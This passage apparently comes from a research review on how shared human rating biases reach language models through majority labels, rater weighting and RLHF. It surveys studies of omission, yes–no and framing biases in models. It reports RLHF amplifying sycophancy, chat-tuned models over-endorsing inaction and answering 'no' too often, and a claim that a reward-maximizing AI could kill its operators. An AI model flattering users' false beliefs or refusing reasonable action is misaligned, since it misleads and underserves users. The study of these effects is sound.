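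The two camps therefore disagree about cases such as Erlandsson's, in which most participants chose one relative over three strangers and nearly half chose fellow citizens over a larger group of foreigners. The participants were deciding whom to help, and special obligations, if they exist, apply to that decision. A developer who records the majority's choice as a label takes a side in the dispute by calling it a bias. But even if the choice is right, the label is correct only for people with the same relationship to the patients, since a foreigner's special obligations would favor the other group.

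Most labels come from asking raters whether somebody else acted wrongly, which is a different question. Special obligations belong to the person who acts. If a mother may save her own child before two others, she may do so no matter who judges her, and raters from her town and from the other children's town should agree. A defender of partiality therefore has no more reason than Godwin to accept a verdict that depends on the rater's own group. When two sets of raters read the same facts and each sides with its own group, at least one set is wrong.

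Some philosophers, including Sarah Stroud, argue that loyalty extends to judgment, because a good friend gives a friend the benefit of the doubt. Even if they are right, the argument applies only to actual friendships. Raters have no relationship with an invented member of their own party, and the participants in Tajfel's experiments had none with the other admirers of Klee. Both sides of the dispute can therefore count it as bias when a rater excuses a stranger's theft or cruelty, or condemns it more severely, because the stranger belongs to the rater's group.

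## How shared biases pass from labels into a trained model

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the collected labels. The simplest such model is a classifier, which takes a vignette as input and outputs a probability that the action in it is acceptable. The labels don't record why raters gave their verdicts, so the model learns from verdicts caused by a vignette's wording in the same way as from verdicts based on its facts.

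### Individual labels and majority labels

Developers usually train classifiers by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the verdict a rater actually gave. If a share $q$ of raters approve of an action and the model gives approval the probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $p = q$. A model trained on individual labels therefore does best by learning the rate at which raters approve.

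Suppose 70% of people approve of an action when the vignette counts lives saved and 45% when it counts deaths. This 25-point shift is a little smaller than the one the Many Labs project found for the disease problem. If the developer happened to write the vignettes in terms of lives saved, a model trained on individual labels learns to predict 70% approval. That number reflects both the framing effect and the disagreement of three raters in ten.

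Before training, many developers reduce the ratings of each case to a majority label, which hides how raters split. Over many similar cases, the model learns how often the majority approves rather than what share of people approve.

| Labels used in training | Model's answer if the vignettes count lives saved | If they count deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 70% | 45% |
| Majority of 5 raters | 84% | 41% |
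| Majority of 25 | 98% | 31% |
| Majority of 101 | over 99.9% | 16% |

Hiring more raters per case makes the majority labels more repeatable and the model's predictions more extreme. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) derives the same pattern in a more general setting. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so outcomes it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. The paper's theory predicts that a model trained on individual labels is calibrated, while the calibration of a model trained on majority labels worsens as the number of labels per item increases.

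### Confidence about raters and confidence about morality

The model's 98% correctly predicts how often a majority of 25 raters would approve of the action, but it is not the probability that the action is acceptable. The 70% figure is also only an estimate of what raters say under one description. If the action is wrong, a model can predict the raters' approval perfectly and still give the wrong answer about whether the action is acceptable.

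When researchers know the correct answers, they can measure how far to trust agreement among raters. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) did this for 39 sets of human labels, on tasks such as recognizing images and detecting toxic comments. It treated the share of raters who chose the most popular answer as the crowd's confidence in that answer. This confidence was typically too low, and it differed from the actual accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. Condorcet's theorem predicts such underconfidence when raters err independently, because a large crowd's answer is then more likely to be correct than its vote share would indicate.

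For ordinary labeling tasks, a 70% majority often justifies more than 70% confidence. This doesn't hold for cases that mislead most raters, where a larger majority is a sign of a stronger shared error. Singer and colleagues also propose a way to correct the confidence figures, but it needs a set of items with known right answers. If a developer used the majority verdict as the answer key for moral labels, the correction would only improve the model's confidence about what most raters would say.

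### What an agreement filter keeps

ETHICS, like many datasets, leaves out items on which raters disagree. For three of its five parts, including commonsense morality, Hendrycks and colleagues required at least four of five raters to agree. To see what this rule does, suppose a dataset has 1,000 cases of three kinds. Nearly everyone judges the clear cases correctly, the divisive cases split the raters, and the misleading cases contain a detail that leads 90% of raters to the wrong verdict.

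| Cases | Number | Raters who are right | Wrong majority labels before the filter | Wrong labels after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Divisive | 150 | 60% | 48 | 13 |
| Misleading | 50 | 10% | 50 | 46 |

The filter lowers the share of wrong labels from 9.8% to 6.6%. But it removes nearly three quarters of the wrong labels on divisive cases and only about 7% of those on misleading ones, so misleading cases rise from half of the wrong labels to more than three quarters. A developer who inspects the filtered dataset will find high agreement everywhere, including on the errors. A stricter rule would remove more divisive cases but would still not catch a mistake that everybody makes.

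ETHICS used stricter rules for some of its data. In the part about character traits, all three raters had to agree. The longer stories came from the same kind of Reddit forum that Lourie and colleagues used, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They counted the upvotes on each comment as votes for its verdict, so these votes are less independent than the direct replies that Lourie and colleagues counted.

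Hendrycks and colleagues also left out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This is reasonable for a test of basic moral knowledge, but a model trained on the resulting data gets hardly any cases on which people disagree. When they gave their models a separate set of about 1,000 stories that had split the forum's users, the models' uncertainty was a poor guide to which stories were controversial. Given one controversial and one clear-cut story, the best model was less confident about the controversial one 69% of the time. The other two models scored 58% and 56%, and guessing would give 50%.

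Ten workers from India relabeled each short example in the commonsense test set to check whether the labels varied by culture. Their majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. This is good evidence that most of these labels do not depend on American custom, but it can't rule out errors that Indian and American raters share.

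### Weighting raters by their agreement

A more sophisticated alternative to a simple majority vote gives more weight to better raters. Dawid and Skene developed the best-known method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from several recorded answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), it has been widely used in crowdsourcing ever since. Its key assumption is that raters' errors are independent of one another for a given true label.

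Nobody knows in advance which raters are reliable, so the method alternates between two estimates, as *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes. It infers the labels from the raters' estimated reliability, then re-estimates each rater's reliability from how often that rater matches the inferred labels, and repeats. In the full version, each rater has a table of error rates, one for every combination of true label and given answer. If there are two equally common verdicts and rater $m$ has the same accuracy $a_m$ on both, the method reduces to a vote in which that rater's weight is

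$$w_m = \ln\frac{a_m}{1-a_m}$$

Suppose that five raters judge 100 cases. All five give the right verdict on 80 of them. The other 20 contain a detail that misleads four of the raters but not the fifth, so the four are each 80% accurate and the fifth is 100% accurate. But the method usually starts by estimating accuracy from the majority verdicts, which makes the four look 100% accurate and the fifth only 80%. If we cap the estimates at 99% to avoid infinite weights, each of the four gets a weight of 4.6 and the unbiased rater gets 1.4.

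The next round produces the same labels, so the estimates stop changing. The majority was already wrong on each misleading case, so the weights leave the verdict unchanged but raise the confidence in it. The vote is four to one, but the weighted calculation gives odds of about 24 million to one in favor of the wrong verdict because it treats the four matching errors as independent evidence. A developer who used the reliability scores to decide whom to rehire would drop the unbiased rater first.

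The method works well on the problem it was designed for. If one rater is careless or condemns everything, the method can detect this by comparing that rater's answers with the others', and it gives that rater less weight. It can correct any bias that most of the other raters lack. Singer and colleagues found that the method was overconfident across their 39 datasets, while simple vote shares were underconfident. Shared errors would cause overconfidence, but so would other failures of the model. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) reports that the method also overfits, meaning that it treats chance patterns in limited data as real.

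### How Delphi got its labels

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Delphi paper, explains more clearly where the system's 1.7 million judgments came from. The team assembled them from four existing datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, and 21,000 are short ETHICS scenarios. The team had no direct access to the original raters, who were mostly educated white Americans.

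Delphi's training data also contains fewer human judgments than examples, because software turned single judgments into several examples. For instance, the software took the statement that it is kind to protect others' feelings and made a second, false statement that it is rude to do so. Delphi learned to agree with the first and reject the second. This helps the model handle varied phrasing, but if a rater's judgment was wrong, the error appears in the training data several times and looks independently supported.

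Delphi's answers to new examples matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. This figure is a good measure of how well Delphi predicts such raters, but a bias shared by the training raters and the people who check the answers cannot lower it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model built this way is susceptible to the "systemic, shared prejudices" of crowdworkers.

They therefore also ran a test that doesn't rely on a crowd. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups and treated any denial of a right as an error. Delphi denied 1.3% of the resulting statements, most often for poor and homeless people. The rate fell to 0.2% when the statements used "should have the right" instead of "have the right". "Have the right" can be read as a claim about how the world is, so some of the denials may have been accurate descriptions of injustice.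 Either way, the 92.8% figure did not reveal them.

To build an improved version, Delphi+, the team collected judgments on 78,131 questions that users had put to a public demonstration of Delphi. At least three raters saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. Errors on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. But seeing an answer first can bias all the raters toward it, as seeing the crowd's running total did in Simoiu and colleagues' experiment.

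### Preference training adds pressure

Chatbot developers usually supplement moral verdicts by asking raters which of two answers to the same request is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train another model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

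$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Suppose that raters respond to the true quality $u$ of an answer but overvalue one feature, such as describing a policy by the lives it saves instead of the deaths it allows. Let $f$ be 1 for answers with this feature and 0 for the others, and let $c$ be the size of the undeserved bonus. Raters then prefer A with probability

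$$\sigma\big[(u_A+c f_A)-(u_B+c f_B)\big]$$

Training with cross-entropy makes the reward model match these probabilities, so with enough comparisons it learns the score $r = u + cf$, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. If two answers are equally good and raters pick the one with the feature 70% of the time, then $c = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Adding raters from the same population only makes the estimate of this bonus more precise.

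The next step is to optimize the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for the ideal result of training that maximizes reward without moving too far from the original model. If the original model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the new probability is

$$\pi_\beta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization. If answers with and without the feature are equally good on the whole, inserting $r = u + cf$ multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{\beta c}$. Suppose that half of the original model's answers have it. With the bonus of 0.85, the share rises to 70% at $\beta = 1$, 93% at $\beta = 3$ and 99% at $\beta = 5$. Raters who favored the feature in seven pairs out of ten have produced a model that almost always uses it.

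The bonus can also give a worse answer the higher score. Suppose unbiased raters would prefer one answer to another 65% of the time. If only the second answer has the feature, it scores higher, because its bonus is larger than the difference in quality.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Optimization makes a feature more common exactly when the original model's answers with the feature have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than its answers without it. A bonus for the feature may therefore fail to make it more common, because answers with the feature may be worse in other ways. The increase is also small if the original model almost always or almost never uses the feature, because there is little variation to select from. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem applies to any feature of an answer. In their experiments,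 reward models often gave agreement higher scores, and this changed behavior in every setup they examined.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to preferences that shift with the rater's state. In practice, biases may transfer less completely than the equations suggest. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how raters rank conflicting principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Reward models trained on the raters' choices could closely reproduce their priorities, but language models trained with such feedback did not necessarily do so. A bias that is clear in the reward model can therefore be weaker or different in the language model.

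### Are raters' errors regular enough to learn?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes this problem in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best way to predict their answers is to predict the errors too. A model that learns faithfully from human feedback therefore learns a distorted account of what people want. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards its human operators assign would kill them.

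If raters' errors are regular, training penalizes a model for failing to reproduce them. Suppose the training data contains two equivalent descriptions of an action, and 70% of raters approve of it under one description but only 45% under the other. A model that recognized the two as equivalent and predicted 57.5% approval for both would have an average cross-entropy about 5% higher than a model that reproduced the framing effect.

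Some biases produce more regular errors than others. A constant preference for one's own group is simple and easy to learn. In McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis, the size of valence framing effects varied widely between cases, so a model would need many examples to predict them well. The claim about lethality also depends on how powerful the system is and how strongly it optimizes for the score, which evidence about raters cannot show. Actual training stops far short of maximizing the score perfectly, partly because developers limit how far the model can move from its starting point.

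In an apparently opposite result, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can outperform everyone it imitates. They trained models on records of human chess games, using only players below a certain rating. The models saw moves and results but no assessment of whether a move was good. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and models trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

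This happened only when the researchers lowered the models' temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks anything other than its most likely option. A model that fits its data perfectly gives each move the average of the probabilities that the players give it, and Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from this average can't beat the best of the players. At a temperature near zero, the model instead almost always makes the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote. A weak player's occasional blunder then disappears, because most other players would not have made it in the same position.

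A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its data were less varied and suggest that this is why. Extra random mistakes may explain how a 1000 player differs from a 1500 player, but not how a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player. Presumably, the stronger players shared many of their remaining weaknesses.

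The chess result therefore depends on the same condition as Condorcet's theorem, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about learning. A model can remove the mistakes that differ between raters, and so judge better overall than any of them, while keeping every mistake that most of them make. Lowering the temperature makes these shared mistakes more frequent. A model that has learned that 70% of raters approve of something will approve 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at a temperature near zero. If approval is wrong, its error rate rises from 70% to nearly 100%.

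*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways a model might surpass its teachers. Abreu and colleagues trained a small language model on text by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But they note that people without expertise often share misconceptions, so a model often won't be able to surpass them this way.

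A second route doesn't require independent errors. If people write mostly about what they know, the data on each topic comes mainly from those who understand it. There is little room for this in moral labeling, because the developer decides which cases a rater sees, and even philosophers who specialize in ethics showed order effects. The third route is to combine knowledge that no single teacher has in full. For instance, a model that has learned arithmetic from other text might work out that two descriptions of an epidemic are equivalent. It could then correct a framing effect, but training on raters' verdicts would still reward it for reproducing the effect.

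### Models trained on moral judgments

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four language models (trained existing models further) on ETHICS labels, brain scans of people judging moral scenarios, or both. Their best model reached 92.3% on the commonsense test, compared with 90.4% for the best model of Hendrycks and colleagues. Adding the scans did not improve accuracy.

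They also measured how well a model's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people reading the same scenarios. None of the training improved these predictions significantly. For one model, the average correlation was 0.17 before training on ETHICS and 0.15 afterwards. So a model can get better at giving raters' verdicts without its internal activity becoming more like people's brain activity by this measure. Despite the title, the experiment did not test for framing effects or any other bias in judgment, so it doesn't show whether the models learned one from the labels.

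ETHICS provides a more direct hint that models learn shared biases from labels. For one part of the dataset, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. Hendrycks and colleagues then trained a model to score scenarios using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. The model scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7. It scored saving 1,000 lives at 8.8 and saving a million at 9.338. Under the formula, that difference means the model predicts that only 63% of raters would rank saving a million higher.

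These scores look like valence framing and scope insensitivity, but their source is uncertain. The model may have picked up the associations of "half empty" from its pretraining text, before it was trained on any labels. It also scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, a ranking that hardly any rater would give. Another model from the same project gave a higher probability that advising a woman to be sterilized "to improve the gene pool" was clearly wrong if her name was Lauren (55%) than if it was Ruth (46%), and no known human bias explains that. To show that a model inherited a bias, researchers would have to measure the same bias in the raters, then check that it appears in the model only after training on their labels.

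## Which biases have been measured in language models

Researchers could test whether raters taught a model to prefer inaction by first measuring how much more harshly the raters judge harmful acts than equally harmful omissions. They could then look for the same difference in the combined labels and in the model's judgments before and after training on those labels.

An experiment could train two copies of one pretrained model on labels for the same cases, one copy on labels from raters who read the first wording and the other on labels from raters who read the second. If the copies' judgments then differed in the same way as the raters', only the labels could explain the difference.

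None of the studies below does all of this. Most compare finished models with people who had no part in training them, or compare a model with itself under two wordings. If models have a bias that people lack, that is evidence against their having inherited it from people, but a bias that is only stronger in models could still be inherited, because majority labels and reward optimization can both turn a slight human leaning into a strong one.

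### Doing nothing and saying no

Omission bias, which is well known in people, is a preference for harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this bias in people and language models. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

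In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and the four models answered 22 dilemmas. In thirteen of these, including cases of medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing, following a moral rule led to a worse overall outcome. The models usually endorsed inaction in those thirteen, and did so more often than people did. They favored inaction whether or not the action broke a rule, so strict rule-following does not explain the result.

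The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in these dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for one question, about a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. On these figures, all of the models' extra altruism came from cases where the altruistic choice was to do nothing.

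A second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the questions. The models again showed omission bias, and they also showed a yes–no bias, a tendency to favor one answer word even when reversing the question changes what that word means. Most of the models said "no" too often. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in models' answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. 404 Media reports that people's answers to the two forms of a question differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

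Yes–no bias and omission bias are easy to confuse, because "no" is often also the answer that recommends doing nothing. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate needs help. A model answers yes to "Do you leave the call?" 20% of the time and yes to "Do you stay on the call?" 50% of the time, so it chooses leaving 20% of the time under the first question and 50% under the second. The 30-point gap is the yes–no bias. The average rate of leaving, 35%, leans toward staying, but that may reflect a preference for the call rather than for inaction. Testing for omission bias also requires a version in which you are already sitting with your roommate and would have to get up to join the call. If the model favors staying put in both versions, it is favoring inaction.

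Cheung and colleagues say that people do not show the yes–no bias, and the human gap of 4.6 points is small. But if the gap is real and most raters saw the same form of the question, a majority vote could still magnify it where opinion is nearly even. The small gap therefore makes it less likely that models inherited the bias from people, but does not rule it out.

### Before and after training for chat

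In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The second had also been trained to work as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, was Llama 3.1 further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*). Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases.

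This comparison comes closest to a before-and-after test. The versions of Llama 3.1 share the same pretraining, so the pretraining text alone cannot explain why only the chat version shows the biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chat.

Averaged human verdicts may not have caused these biases. Training for chat usually includes example answers, raters' choices between answers, and the developer's own rules about harmful requests. Any of these could teach a model that "no" and "don't" are the safe replies. Raters might also prefer cautious advice from a chatbot without being equally cautious in their own moral judgments, which would be a shared bias about how chatbots should talk. Nobody measured either bias in the data that Meta used to train the chat version, so we can't tell these explanations apart from the comparison.

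Centaur was trained on people's choices in experiments, but it did not show the exaggerated biases. This is modest evidence against the simplest explanation, that models inherit these biases from people. However, few of those experiments may have involved moral dilemmas. The pretrained model's result is also ambiguous, because a model that answered almost at random would show neither bias. The comparison is limited to three versions from one model family.

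### Separating a view from the form of the answer

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve?" may oppose the action, favor the word "no", favor whichever option comes last, or avoid agreeing with what a question proposes. Reversing the question shows that something besides the model's view affected the answer, but not what.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these features independently. The experiment used 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Several models ran with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and 1,353,104 trials. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two, which were about veterinary care.

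In each dilemma, one course of action follows cost–benefit reasoning and the other follows a moral rule. Let $p_+$ be how often a model picks the cost–benefit course when "yes" stands for it ("Do you approve?"), and $p_-$ how often it does so when "no" stands for it ("Do you oppose?"). Huang then computes

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

A pull toward one word raises one of $p_+$ and $p_-$ and lowers the other, so it tends to cancel in $z$. If $p_+$ is 0.3 and $p_-$ is 0.8, then $z$ is 0.1, a slight lean toward the cost–benefit course, and the difference $b$ is −0.5, a strong pull toward "no".

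That pull may still be toward a place on the page. Huang therefore asked both questions with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the values of $b$ in the two orders, then

$$\text{word} = \frac{b_1+b_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{b_1-b_2}{2}$$

A bias toward a word has the same sign in both orders, whereas a bias toward the last option favors "no" in one order and "yes" in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a $b_1$ of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. The same formulas give a $b_2$ of −0.49, so printing "no" first would have nearly halved the apparent bias.

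A tendency to answer "yes" could also reflect either a preference for the word or a preference for affirming what the question proposes. To separate the two, Huang had the models answer with A or B, and varied which letter stood for the affirmative answer, which answer came first, and whether the question was about approving or opposing. A model might still tend to affirm both that it approves of a course of action and that it opposes it, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

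| Model | Apparent yes–no bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The first three columns use yes-or-no answers and the last uses A and B. Negative numbers mean a bias toward "no" or the last option, and a positive value for verdict attachment means a bias toward affirming. The Claude figures are less precise than they look because Huang got fewer complete sets of usable answers than planned.

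Luna has the largest verdict attachment of all 23 configurations, even though the usual test makes it look almost unbiased and Sonnet 4.5 look heavily biased. Luna's verdict attachment persisted with other pairs of labels and at every level of reasoning, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42. Its word effect may be tiny because a pull toward the word "no" offsets a pull toward affirming. Claude Sonnet 5 also had small apparent biases despite verdict attachment of 0.26 and 0.32 in two configurations. Every configuration showed at least one of these pulls, although all of them were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

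More reasoning reduced some biases but not others. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the pull toward a position but left the pull toward a word. Luna's apparent bias hardly changed with reasoning, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

A small bias can also mean that the dilemmas were too easy for the model. Huang had the models rate each course and its alternative on numerical scales, and used the difference, $\theta$, as a measure of their view that needs no yes-or-no answer. The relation to their verdicts is

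$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that reward models use, $m$ is how far the form of the question shifts the model, and $s$ is how gradually its verdict changes as its view changes. With $m = 0.1$ and $s = 0.2$, reversing the question moves an undecided model by about 24 percentage points. If $\theta$ is 0.8, it moves the same model by less than two. GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning, was undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still barely moved, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but it was undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curve suggests two large pulls in opposite directions.

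Huang's results change what we can conclude from the yes–no bias that Cheung and colleagues found. The gap between a model's answers to a question and to its reverse is the sum of several pulls, which differ from model to model and may cancel out. Huang tested later models, so we can't tell from that experiment which pulls affected GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. But raters' shared moral errors would be an odd explanation for a pull toward the last option on a page. Huang classed the courses of action by whether they follow a rule, not by whether they involve acting, so the results don't affect the finding of omission bias.

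### The same conflict told differently

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" do something in 14 dilemmas. Four small models (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4) seemed to endorse the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not", where disagreement counted as endorsement. They rejected about three quarters of the statements under either wording.

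Rejecting both statements is consistent if the action is permissible but not required. Human coders found only one explicit judgment of that kind among 198 responses, though they found that the agree-or-disagree count overstated real endorsement by 38%. Larger commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 versions, were mostly more stable. Reasoning reduced the instability of Grok 4.1 by 57%.

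Language models' moral verdicts also depend on who tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used software to rewrite 2,939 quarrels from the Reddit forum without changing the conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B changed 7.5% of their verdicts after trivial edits, such as a different time of day. This is about as often as their verdicts differed between repeated runs on the original text (4–13%). Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

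Point of view can also affect people, as the trolley experiments with "you" and "John" showed. But the 24.3% figure is not directly comparable with the reversals that psychologists count, because the rewriting also removed the forum's customary language and changed the closing question, and each verdict had five possible values. The models gave the same verdict under all three ways of presenting the task in only 35.7% of a further set of cases.

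For *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 human-labeled first-person sentences from ETHICS, such as a claim to deserve a raise for hard work, and made 26 variants of each with different pronouns, names and genders. Nine models classified all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair. The models tended to favor non-binary subjects and disfavor men. The most accurate model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, was 19.6% more likely to call a sentence fair if it described one non-binary person in the third person, and 22.9% more likely to call it unfair if it addressed several men.

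The ETHICS raters labeled only the "I" versions. Fernandes and colleagues copied those labels to the variants, so the study can't show whether people would make the same distinctions. Some variants may also differ in meaning, because "as a man, I deserve" can suggest that being a man is part of the reason.

Irrelevant text elsewhere in the prompt can also affect verdicts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant stories before moral questions. Unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 (3B) more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases. But neutral and pleasant stories also made this model choose worse, so much of the drop was probably a reaction to extra text of any kind. GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect when judging other people's behavior. The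 idea came from experiments on how pleasant smells or noise affect people. Those experiments resemble the priming studies that later failed to replicate, so Shaw and colleagues may have found a bias in models that is weak or absent in people.

Models can also give similar ratings to scenarios that people judge very differently. Schröder and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. They then changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by rewording them slightly. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and cutting it off "to shave him" at +0.48. GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. Centaur also diverged from people on the reworded scenarios, although it was trained on human responses. A high correlation with average human ratings is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned people's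 reasons or their biases.

### Context that affects people too

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compares how the same changes to moral dilemmas affect the judgments of people and language models. In each of 302 dilemmas, an agent could break a moral rule. Some variants spelled out the benefits of breaking it, some described the suffering vividly, and some replaced strangers with people close to the agent. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, from small Llama and Qwen versions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas.

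Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect, followed by vivid suffering and then relationships. The order was reversed in people, with relationships moving them by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit benefits by 8.3. These human figures are close together and come from few dilemmas, so their order may be partly due to chance.

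Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments most were the ones that shifted each model's most. For the six models they report in detail, 17 of 18 correlations were positive, but only three exceeded about 0.45, the threshold for significance with 20 dilemmas. Models and people shift in the same direction, but there is little evidence that the same dilemmas shift them most. The shifts also aren't clearly errors, because benefits are a reason to act under many moral theories, and defenders of special obligations think that a relationship is too.

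The models in this study judged each dilemma in a fresh session, as in Huang's study. This keeps one case from influencing the next, but it also makes it impossible to detect an order effect like the one the footbridge case produces in people.

### Numbers, victims and groups

Direct tests of scope insensitivity in current models are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. An earlier study reported that most models, like people, prefer to save the larger number. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated the study with Llama 2 (7B) and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all the model's apparent preferences.

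They traced part of the problem to how the earlier study generated its dilemmas, which spread features unevenly between the two labels. If the option that saves more people appears as Case 2 in 60% of dilemmas, a model that always answers "Case 2" will seem to prefer saving more people. In a balanced set, some models had no significant preference on several features. Even a sound result would show only whether a model favors the larger group when shown both groups, as people do, not how it responds when shown one number at a time.

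Tests of the identifiable victim effect are equally scarce. Sauter and Schirmer's vivid descriptions come close, but they intensify the victims' suffering without identifying a particular victim. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) measured a related tendency to credit people with better moral character because they have been wronged. On a nine-point scale, being a victim raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings by 1.9 points, ChatGPT 5 Thinking's by 1.4, Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.7 and DeepSeek V3.1's by 0.5, which was close to the human figure. People and models share this bias, and it is often larger in models, as inheritance with amplification would predict. But the study tested only finished models, so the bias could equally have come from their pretraining text.

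Researchers have studied in-group favoritism more, though much of this work measures the tone of generated text instead of moral verdicts. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) found that ten Chinese models generally wrote more positively about "us" than about "them". Hostility toward outsiders was particularly strong in pretrained models, and instruction tuning partly reduced the difference. Cheung and colleagues found the reverse for Llama 3.1. A bias that is strongest before fine-tuning most likely comes from the human-written text used in pretraining, so cleaner labels alone would not remove it.

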